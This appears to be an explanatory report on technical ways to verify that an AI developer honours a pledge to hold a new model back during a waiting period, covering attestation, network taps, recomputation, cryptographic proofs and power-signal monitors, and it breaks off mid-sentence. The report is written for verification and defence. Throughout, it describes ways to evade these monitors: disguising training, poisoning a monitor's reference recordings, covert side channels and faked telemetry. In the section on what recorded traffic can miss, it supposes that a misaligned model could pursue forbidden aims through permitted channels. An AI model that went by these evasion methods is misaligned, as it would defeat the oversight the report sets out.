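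Inspecting a chip doesn't establish that it can be trusted, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Researchers have demonstrated malicious changes that add no components to a chip, leave its layout unchanged and are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system", and advises the field to give very low priority to developing general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rivals could both trust. Under the draft's design, each side relies on its own processors and cross-checks the results.

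Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful. They want the guarantee processor to be open source, with a supply chain that all parties monitor, and robust even against states. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier could take apart a random sample of chips, scan them layer by layer and compare them with the published design, although how to make that comparison is unsolved. The disagreement is largely about whether inspection can ever show that a chip has no hidden function. The proposals also differ in how soon they could be used, because flexHEGs need new hardware while Cankaya wants something that can be added to existing data centres within weeks or months. Ansari cites an estimate that building new controls into AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years, followed by another 4 years before enough of the chips were in use.

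### The case for a domestic auditor

An American auditor checking an American company doesn't have to assume that the government, the chip maker and the developer are conspiring. NVIDIA made no promise about Anthropic's research, and issuing a false certificate would endanger its business of selling security to many other customers. An auditor who trusts NVIDIA can use existing hardware, but still has to worry that the developer might tamper with it.

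Hardware that reveals tampering may be enough, even if it can't prevent it. Ansari argues for this approach by analogy with nuclear inspections. To defeat attestation across many machines, a developer would need technicians and would have to hide the traces from inspectors, which doesn't seem worth doing to gain two weeks.

For domestic regulation in the near term, Ansari suggests an even cheaper source of evidence, the counters already in the H100 that track its operations, memory use, communication with other chips and power consumption. A regulator could adapt them for cooperative companies and leave enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. But the counters were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against deliberate deception. They also measure how hard a chip worked but not which model it ran, so they would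 help more with accounting for chip-hours than with establishing whether the new weights were used.

Attestation would help show which model each job ran on if the auditor approved the software that signs the statements. The auditor could then set aside the jobs that provably ran on older models and read only those that ran on the new one. For jobs on chips without attestation, the auditor would need other evidence.

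The arrangement also depends on the developer and the chip maker being different companies. Google trains the Gemini models and designs its own AI chips. If it made a pledge like Anthropic's and ran its models on those chips, the certificate behind each attestation would come from Google, and the auditor would first have to find out who controlled the signing keys.

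## Recording network traffic and re-running samples of the work

An auditor can depend less on whoever holds the signing keys by rerunning some recorded requests on the declared model and comparing the outputs. Researchers call this recomputation. If a request logged as running on the old model actually ran on the new one, rerunning it on the old model will almost certainly produce a different answer.

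The auditor needs a reliable record of what went into the chips and what came out, and a place to re-run the work without exposing the developer's secrets. Naci Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes a way to provide both. The developer and the verifier first commit to a record of all the traffic and later check random samples of it.

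### One request through the system

Suppose that on the fifth day of a waiting period, an engineer asks the new model to repair a security tool. The request goes to a cluster, a group of connected chips that runs the model.

1. The request enters the cluster over a cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, captures both. It also captures everything else on the cable, such as other users' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands.
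2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data. The groups take no account of where one request ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes go to the verifier and the developer at the same moment, and each notes the time. The tap sends no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could carry hidden information.
4. The developer computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. It keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.
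5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice to a sealed environment inside the developer's data centre.
6. The developer supplies the data behind those hashes, the matching manifest entries and the technical settings of the original run.
7. Computers in the sealed environment check the data against the hashes, reassemble the request and run it again on the declared model.
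8. Software then screens the request and the answer for forbidden uses.
9. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides. For a request that passes, the result may contain nothing but the hashes that the verifier picked. For one that fails, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The verifier would learn that a randomly chosen piece of traffic was permitted work on the declared model, but not which tool the engineer was repairing.

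If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. A re-run that gives a different output leads to an investigation. If the computers in the sealed environment disagree, that also leads to an investigation, and no result leaves the environment.

The sealed environment can check whether the manifest is accurate. The manifest would let the verifier concentrate on certain kinds of traffic, such as requests to the new model. Otherwise, the verifier would have to demand long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting complete files.

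Parts of this system already exist for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, the Frankfurt stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its trading network. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their tap would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The working draft's target cost for the whole system is less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent.

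The two sides also have to agree on what the tap should hash. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists options ranging from the entire packet to only its contents. Each packet has a header containing technical details, and computers fill some header fields with arbitrary numbers that could conceal a message. Cankaya and colleagues' device therefore overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate.

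The developer is responsible for storing the records. Until May 2026, a US government memorandum called for federal agencies with the most advanced security logging to keep complete records of their network traffic for 72 hours. With a 14-day waiting period, a developer would have to keep its records for at least 14 days, plus however long the audit took.

### How the design protects weights and customer data

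The sealed environment handles the data that the developer most wants to protect, including the model's weights, and some of the computers in it belong to the verifier. The working draft calls for at least three groups of computers with different suppliers and software. The developer trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. All the groups receive the same inputs, and no data leaves the environment unless their outputs match. The environment might fit into three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a data centre.

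Most of the protection comes from simple optical parts that control where data can go. A splitter, made of fused glass fibres, sends the same light to two receivers, so the developer can see exactly what the verifier's computers send out and compare it with its own calculation. Splitters contain no electronics that could hide a malicious function, and either side can inspect one under a microscope. The verifier's choice of hashes enters through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction.

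Light can also carry information in its timing or wavelength. A relay that belongs to the developer removes this information from outgoing results by converting the light into an electrical signal and back. The verifier receives a copy of the relay's output and can check that the developer hasn't changed the message.

Under this design, no prompts, answers or weights leave the building, even in encrypted form. A computer could still leak one bit of information to the verifier by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which blocks a result. The two sides would agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate. According to the draft, even a few leaked bits could matter when the verifier's own machines are working on secret data.

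Re-running a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for the verifier to inspect fully. The draft therefore proposes using a small, simple computer that the verifier trusts. This computer sends the fast chips the input but not the answer that the developer recorded, then compares the chips' answer with the recorded one. A compromised chip can't forge a match because it never receives the recorded answer.

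Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle on a smaller scale. A system called CIVET analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows the inspectors only whether the object passes. But a detector reading is far simpler than a language model's work, so the software that judges it can be far simpler too. An auditor under contract to an American developer could probably do without some of these precautions, such as the third party's computers, if the developer trusted the auditor's staff with more of its data.

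### Why the same calculation gives different answers

Comparing outputs is harder because a model can give different answers to the same request. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software and got 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely next token.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the total. For example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

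A language model performs huge numbers of such sums, and chips split them up and compute the parts in parallel. The order of addition depends on the chip type, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. A busy server might have handled the engineer's request in a batch of 40, whereas the auditor re-runs it alone. A tiny difference can then change one token, and all the text after it may change too.

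If the verifier has to tolerate such differences, a dishonest developer can blame a real discrepancy on rounding. The developer might also hide messages in its choice between equally acceptable outputs. Researchers have responded either by measuring how much variation is normal or by recording enough detail to reproduce the rounding exactly.

### Measuring how much variation is normal

DiFR ("divergence from reference") relies on how models choose tokens. The model gives each possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise.

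The verifier doesn't have to write the answer again. It feeds the finished text through the model in a single pass, which can process three to five times as many tokens per second as writing them. At each position, it works out which token it would have picked. More than 98 percent of these picks match the record. Where they differ, the method calculates

δ = [s(v) + T × g(v)] − [s(r) + T × g(r)],

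where v is the verifier's token, r the recorded token, s the model's score, g the noise and T the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. A match gives δ = 0, and a near tie that rounding could have tipped gives a small value. A different model or setting produces more mismatches or larger ones, so the verifier averages δ over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They collected about a million tokens from each of nine setups per model. Some setups were honest variations, such as a different type of chip, while others were deliberately wrong, such as a copy of the model with its weights compressed to four bits each, which saves memory but slightly changes the answers. The method separated the compressed copies from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens.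 Compressing only the model's working memory was a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The method works best when the verifier uses the same kind of hardware and software as the developer. In tests that treated several different setups as honest, the method could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes in the largest model, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

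A second version of DiFR compares the model's internal calculations. The developer saves a compressed fingerprint of these calculations while the model runs, and two tokens are then enough to detect the four-bit copy. But a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a developer can run any existing text through a model and save the fingerprint. An auditor who must establish which model did the work would therefore need the token comparison too.

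The experiments compared a model with altered versions of itself. Two separate models should be easier to tell apart, since their weights have much less in common than those of an original and its compressed copy. Two checkpoints from neighbouring days of the same training run might be harder to tell apart. The experiments did not cover that case, but it would matter under annawang's rule, which gives each checkpoint its own waiting period.

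Developers also have commercial reasons to adopt such checks. An error in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company detected it, and one of the paper's authors works at Anthropic. The token comparison needs no changes to vLLM, a widely used open program for running models, but the verifier needs access to the weights, so for a closed model it would have to work inside something like the sealed environment. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its tokens.

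### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the verifier doesn't have to accept any differences between the recorded output and the re-run. Cankaya ran standard inference software on rented NVIDIA chips, usually with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs matched in every bit as long as the type of chip, the software, the format of the weights and how the model was split across chips stayed the same. Two chips of the same type also gave identical results. Changing the batch size often altered the output, but changing the content of the other requests in the batch never did.

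On this account, most of the apparent randomness comes from conditions that nobody recorded. The exception is software in which several parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in some programs for models with compressed weights. In one case, switching to a different program for the same model solved the problem.

To make an exact re-run possible, the developer has to record:

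- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format that the chips used
- how it split the model across chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom programs
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it usually takes one whole number per step.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on ordinary processors, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the most complex part of the model, the program exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers for a text of 4,000 tokens. Imitating a chip in software is slow, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could be enough to audit a large fleet, because the verifier re-runs only a small sample.

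Exact re-runs also make rounding useful as evidence. The last digits of the output depend on the hardware and software, so they can expose a false declaration about either. They can also reveal that the developer added an undeclared request to a batch, since a larger batch may change the rounding of the declared requests. This doesn't always work, because some batch sizes produce identical results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, designed the software for its V4 model to give the same output at any batch size, which makes re-runs simpler but removes this clue. Cankaya suggests that a rule could require software whose rounding varies with batch size.

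The imitation program has covered only a small model with a simpler design than most frontier models. Frontier models are usually "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each token. Several such models also gave identical results in repeated runs on real chips, and Cankaya expects that the program could cover them without new types of calculation. Verifiers would need to do more work to cover chips from other makers, although researchers have already studied the rounding of some AMD chips in a similar way.

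### Can a whole fleet work this way?

A commenter on the online working draft objected that a demonstration with one model provides little evidence about a developer's entire fleet. Exact re-runs require every component to behave predictably, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips and any custom code. One unpredictable component prevents an exact match, and a routine software update can too. The commenter expected a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare" that would slow down honest work and give developers a reason to move it to unmonitored chips.

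Cankaya replied that inference software normally gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that anyone can test this by repeating a run. Developers also have their own reason to want identical results, which is that they make training more stable. The commenter agreed about inference but said training was the harder problem. Each training step depends on the one before, so a verifier needs a saved copy of the model from just before a step to check it without a lot of computation. Cankaya agreed that the two problems are very different and suggested starting with inference. Verifiers would have to audit the finished models until methods for training are ready.

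This concession matters a lot for a waiting period, which mostly restricts inference. But a verifier who can re-run only inference must still check whether chips the developer says are used for training are secretly running the new model.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that making training predictable would slow it by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips. The same slowdown would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to a training run that costs $100 million. The effect is much larger for tensor parallelism, a common technique in which several chips share each calculation. Making communication between those chips predictable currently reduces their bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent, and the paper proposes new software to avoid this.

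The idea of re-running training to check it predates the current proposals. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights, so that inspectors could later check them against the developer's record of the training run. That same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed ways for a developer to show which data it had used to train a model. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* has an auditor repeat the training and then find the exact step where the two runs diverge. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a customer gives the same job to several companies and is guaranteed a correct result if at least one of them is honest. A developer is unlikely to hand its frontier training runs to several outside companies, so Verde suits customers who buy computing better than it suits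 a waiting period.

### Proof without a re-run

Cryptography offers a way to check a calculation without giving the verifier's machines any secret data. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer proves a statement of the form

"I know a w for which C(x, w) = y"

without revealing w. Here C is the calculation that the model performs, x is the public input and y the public output. The secret w can include the weights, the private parts of the input and all the intermediate results. If the developer has already committed to the weights, the proof shows that exactly those weights produced the output. The verifier wouldn't need a sealed environment, and the working draft treats such proofs as a possible replacement for it.

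The obstacle to using cryptographic proofs is the computing they require. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The same chip can run the pass itself in less than a second. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. The working draft assumes one proof for a single pass over the finished text, which is much more practical for an audit.

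No faster system seems to have appeared since, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still called zkLLM the fastest in June 2026. ZKTorch, a more general system from 2025, needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues consider the burden of existing proofs prohibitive and are working on proofs that require less computation in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Proving every request is therefore infeasible, but a developer could prove a small random sample.

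Current proofs also describe a slightly different calculation from the one on the chip, because they use exact arithmetic on whole numbers while AI chips use rounded fractions. This barely affects the quality of the model's predictions, but the outputs may not match exactly. Standard systems also require the developer to publish the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which the developer may want to keep secret.

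Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to solve these problems for training. In their design, the developer hashes intermediate results during training, and network taps provide an independent record. If an auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it on ordinary AI chips and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the hashes. The proof would follow the chips' actual rounding and keep the architecture secret. They expect a working demonstration to take about three years, and list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which frontier developers rely on heavily.

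To show what the work was for, the developer would also have to either prove the result of a program that screens the prompt and answer, or let someone read them.

### The first pilots

The pilot that Amodo Design is building on a rack of H200 chips combines network taps with DiFR. Amodo doesn't appear to have published results for the complete system, but it has published some for a supporting technique called a memory wipe. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then checks that all of it is there, which leaves no room for a hidden model or program. Based on Amodo's first experiments with H200s, *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a newer GB200 machine would take about 24 hours, mostly because of slow disks, or about 43 minutes without the disks. A day is a long time to lose a machine during a 14-day waiting period, so an auditor would probably want machines without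 disks of their own.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test site inside a research institute that runs computing clusters. The first setup has two servers with eight H100 chips each, and ordinary work continues on them during the tests. Lucid's equipment is meant to establish where the chips are, what kind of work they are doing and which model they have loaded. Identifying the loaded model comes closest to what a verifier needs during a waiting period. Lucid currently relies on attestation for this and plans to add recomputation later.

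The institute's security experts design the attacks, and Lucid doesn't see their plan in advance. The experts will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the equipment. The project's targets include estimating computing from power use with an error of at most 10 percent, and detecting chips moved without permission. The project runs for 18 months, and the partners don't seem to have published any attack results yet.

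Frontier developers use far more than sixteen chips. Lucid Computing says that nobody has worked out how to scale up to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest part is the number of devices to install and inspect. It also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for recomputation had advanced well but that most of the work to turn them into a secure system was behind schedule. At the time of the review, nobody had begun attacking a recomputation system to find its weaknesses.

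### What the recorded traffic can miss

Information can leave a cluster without passing through the tap, for example as radio signals or small fluctuations on the power lines. The working draft calls it unrealistic to block such channels completely and proposes using shielding, filters and deliberate interference to hold them below a few kilobits per second. This limit protects model weights much better than research results, which are much smaller. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 250 years to leave, but about 150 megabytes, enough for a great deal of code, could leave in 14 days.

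Even a perfect tap on the outside cables doesn't prevent undeclared work inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap for customers' requests, and they aim to stop results from leaving unnoticed. In an internal research project, agents and experiments may exchange most of their data within the cluster. The working draft suggests drawing the boundary around units of a few hundred chips, so that more of this traffic would cross a tap. Training runs are harder to divide into such units because the chips exchange far more data. Taps on the cables between the units would have to handle that volume, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions about whether the optical signal would remain strong enough.

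The method also cannot reveal hidden data centres. In the discussion of the draft, Cankaya called them a very important problem but left them out of the design because the solutions are more political than technical.

Finally, a completely accurate record can still mislead the verifier about the purpose of the work. Under the design, screening software, which would probably be another AI model, would have to judge that purpose. Commenters on the draft expected such software to raise many false alarms, and warned that a cheater could wait until the verifier got used to dismissing them. One pointed out that the model itself might pursue forbidden aims through permitted channels, in which case all the hashes would still match. The design relies on fear of later exposure to deter cheating, and a misaligned model may not care about being exposed.

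## Detecting undeclared work from power use and other physical signals

Work that never crosses a network tap still uses electricity. A verifier who measures power from outside may notice activity missing from the developer's records, without reading any prompts or code. Ansari lists power monitoring among the few methods that are ready to use now. But nearly all the experiments have been on detecting secret training on chips that are supposed to be doing something else, while Anthropic's pledge mainly restricts what a finished model may work on.

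### Why training and inference leave different traces

Training repeats three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some text. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference consists only of forward passes.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) concludes that training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A developer can spread this energy over a longer period but can't avoid using it. The optimizer update is the clearest sign of training, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). Memory speed limits this phase, so the chip's power dips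 briefly. When many chips train one model, they also pause at every step to exchange results, and the whole group's power falls about once a second.

During inference, the model first reads the prompt, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, and then writes the answer token by token, which depends more on memory speed. A busy server keeps starting and finishing requests, so its power use fluctuates without a steady rhythm. An idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

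Memory use and data traffic provide more clues. When chips train a large model together, they exchange data in a recognisable pattern with each forward and backward pass.

### Classifiers that recognise training

Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, the data a chip reports about itself. They sampled nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. The 1,404 runs, on nine types of NVIDIA chip, totalled about 117 chip-hours. A classifier fitted to these data correctly labelled 98.2 percent of time windows as training or not. It mistook about 3 percent of non-training work for training.

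They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and refitting the classifier to catch them. It reliably caught disguises it had been fitted to, but new ones were harder. In the last round, the evading side knew how the previous classifier worked. The refitted classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of that round's disguised training when the disguise used was not in its data. Training spread over several chips was easier to recognise, with at least 99.6 percent detected on machines with up to eight chips.

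Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power use of a single H200 chip from outside by clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around its supply cables. They made 1,610 recordings of five seconds each, 930 of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. The ordinary work included 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models not in its data.

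They also tested the classifier on each of four disguises after fitting it to the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the power dip of the optimizer update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

The two methods differ more in what the verifier has to trust than in accuracy. The developer controls the software that reads the telemetry and could use it to invent readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume three protections: a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures on the data sent to the verifier, and secure boot for the monitoring software. These raise the same questions about chip makers and signing keys as attestation does. A coil owned by the verifier avoids these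 questions, but the verifier needs access to the machine and must keep the developer from tampering with the coil. Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require continuous monitoring on site.

Telemetry may also conflict with confidential computing. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Energon, that identified a model's family from the power and temperature readings of the chip running it. NVIDIA responded by recommending that customers disable telemetry when they use confidential computing. An auditor who wants both attestation and telemetry would need a way to receive the readings without exposing them to others.

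Energon also suggests that physical signals might help a verifier tell a new model from an old one if their designs differ. Two checkpoints with the same design would probably be much harder to tell apart, because the chip performs the same operations on different numbers.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes that the verifier give the chip timed cryptographic puzzles instead of relying on the chip's own readings or an outside sensor. The response times would help show whether the chip was busy with large-scale work. These tests still run on the developer's hardware.

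### Flagging everything that the developer did not declare

A classifier for prohibited work needs examples of it, and the developer may disguise the work in a way those examples don't cover. Scher and Thiergart doubted that such classifiers would withstand a state trying to fool them. They suggested that inspectors use temporary access to a data centre to record the signals of approved work, then investigate whenever later signals differ from those recordings.

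*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on one H200 chip and a small language model with 168 million parameters. An external coil recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The permitted work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling.

Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and fitted an isolation forest to the permitted work alone. This program scores how unusual each new window is compared with the windows used to fit it. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95 percent of the windows from a second set of recordings of permitted work scored below it. During continuous monitoring, a new window began every second, and an alarm started when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

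The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, although the program had been fitted without any examples of training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes in which training shared time with declared inference. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and the median delay before a new alarm was 3.0 seconds.

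The first of these results is less certain than the second because it comes from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the check. The disguises were also not designed to defeat this check, and they did not include the one that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies.

The check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on the test day, nearly all of it idle time. It raised no alarm in the half hour of inference, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large developer. At that rate, 200,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 7.6 million alarms in 14 days.

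An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, and training that discarded all its changes to the model looked just as suspicious as real training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. Such a monitor would fit a rule that makes unexplained computing a breach in itself.

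The monitor's weak point is its recordings of permitted work. If inspectors leave out a declared activity altogether, the false alarms usually make the mistake obvious. When idling was left out, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time. But if the developer secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can then miss hidden training without raising false alarms that would reveal the problem. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold was enough for the monitor to miss every window of one hidden run.

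The same silent failure can happen by accident. The monitor missed all 188 episodes when the recordings used to set the threshold included idling but those used to fit the program did not.

A verifier can test for this by running some training openly and checking that the monitor detects it. This test caught the accidental failure but missed the one with 18 added windows, because the monitor still detected more than 99 percent of undisguised training. The test therefore has to use training that resembles permitted work as closely as a disguised run would. Inspectors also need to supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. In a smaller test, a reference made from a few minutes of one run led to 29 percent of the same kind of work being flagged on other days.

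Classifiers that learn from examples of training had similar problems with unfamiliar work. Kimpson fitted two such classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. One missed a hidden training run entirely, while the other detected it but misclassified all prompt reading as training.

A complete set of recordings would be much harder to make for an AI company than for Kimpson's single model. The company runs many models under varying loads, and its researchers try new experiments every day. Most of this work is allowed during a waiting period, so the verifier would have to keep recording new kinds of permitted work or accept frequent false alarms. Each new recording would give the developer another chance to pass off prohibited work as permitted.

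### From one chip to a data centre

A single meter on a building's power supply would be far cheaper to install and guard than thousands of coils. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what such a meter would record. Their method looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. This rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so they track its changing frequency with a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

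When training was not concealed, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only one worked well. Its strongest version hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but the method still detected 87 percent of such runs within a day. In small experiments, training hidden this way needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

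These detection rates come from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements but had no data from a real facility, and they had to build their own model of how inference uses power. They warn that some inference, such as processing a large batch of requests together, may have a rhythm like that of training. Energy storage equipment, which a data centre may have for ordinary reasons, could also smooth out the rhythm. The verifier would then need a meter closer to the chips.

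Detecting a large training run is also of limited use during a waiting period, because the developer is allowed to train models throughout and the meter would detect those runs too. It would almost certainly not detect one copy of the new model running on eight chips in a data centre with 200,000, or 0.004 percent of the total.

The verifier could instead add up all the energy used and ask whether the declared work explains it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham work out how much hidden computing would still fit:

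hidden operations ≤ [(r₁ − r₀) × D + U] / c

Here D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, U is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything else, and c is the least energy a hidden operation might need. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

The bound is loose because the energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, it differed by a factor of about 13 between number formats and nearly 2 depending on the numbers being multiplied. Even if the verifier could confirm the number format of the declared work, it could not use the energy total to rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This worst case may be impossible to reach, but in a test on a real chip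 the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity.

Further checks could reduce the bound to 0.059. The verifier would have to re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed during the original run, and be able to assume that the hidden work resembled one of two calculations the researchers had measured. No method of observing the clock speed is ready for use, and re-running the work hardly improves the bound if the clock speed is unknown. The researchers have no version of the formula that covers many chips together. If a bound of 0.059 did apply to 200,000 chips, it would still leave room for hidden computing equivalent to 11,800 of them.

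*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine measurements of power, heat and network activity with other checks, such as cameras, inspectors and mechanisms on the chips.

### Can physical signals separate research from customer service?

During a waiting period, power readings would probably be most useful for confirming that chips reported as idle are idle. Kimpson and colleagues measured 63 to 96 watts on an idle A100, whereas a busy one draws about 370 watts, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Such readings could support the idle hours in the developer's account of its chip-hours.

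Checking that chips assigned to training are not secretly running the new model would be harder. Kimpson's method might work here if inspectors recorded training as the permitted work, but the experiment tested only the reverse. Reinforcement learning would complicate the check, because it already involves a lot of inference.

Once a chip is openly running the new model, the signals discussed so far can't show what the model is working on. A model that reasons about a better training method performs the same kinds of operations as one that answers a customer. Customers also use these models as coding agents, sometimes for AI research, so neither long sessions nor heavy use would identify internal research.

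No published study appears to have tested whether physical signals can distinguish prohibited research from work done for customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends comparing the computing used for internal inference with that used for customers, but the figures would come from the company's own records.

In the closest experiment, *RouteScan*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded how much work each part, or expert, of a mixture-of-experts model did while the model read a prompt. They used this pattern to estimate whether the prompt was harmful. They compared harmful prompts with harmless ones that had nearly the same wording, on four open models and two types of chip. On a collection of prompts not used to fit the detector, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one at least 91 percent of the time.

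So the subject of a request can leave a physical trace, at least in this type of model. But Lv and colleagues needed detailed measurements of each request from inside the chip, which a power meter doesn't provide. They also assumed that the company running the model would report these measurements honestly, and a verifier can't rely on that. Capability research may also be harder to recognise than harmful requests, because the prompts for a safety filter and a capability filter could be almost identical. And RouteScan examines only the reading of the prompt, so it would miss anything an agent did afterwards.

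A signal that reveals the subject of a request may reveal more than the developer wants. In a test with invented medical notes, an attacker could not recover any exact private details from RouteScan's measurements, although some general information leaked. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* cites an attack called MoEcho that used finer measurements to reconstruct a model's answers from the sequence of experts that produced them. If an auditor received measurements that detailed, the developer would have to protect them almost as carefully as the transcripts.

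## How much a random audit can rule out

A large developer's models may handle billions of requests a day, far more than an auditor could re-run and read. The auditor can instead check a random sample and calculate how much prohibited work could have gone undetected.

### From a clean sample to an upper bound

Suppose that a share p of the records breaks the rule and that the auditor's test never makes a mistake. One randomly chosen record is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

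1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the auditor finds nothing, the same formula gives an upper bound on p. At 95 percent confidence, the bound is the share at which a clean sample would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. According to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the bound to software that flags AI-written text, it takes 2,995 clean checks to bring the bound below 0.1 percent. If the true share were 0.1 percent or higher, no more than one such audit in 20 would come out clean. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the true share is below 0.1 percent. The auditor has to fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good enough would require a different calculation.

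Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, gives these figures for a perfect test:

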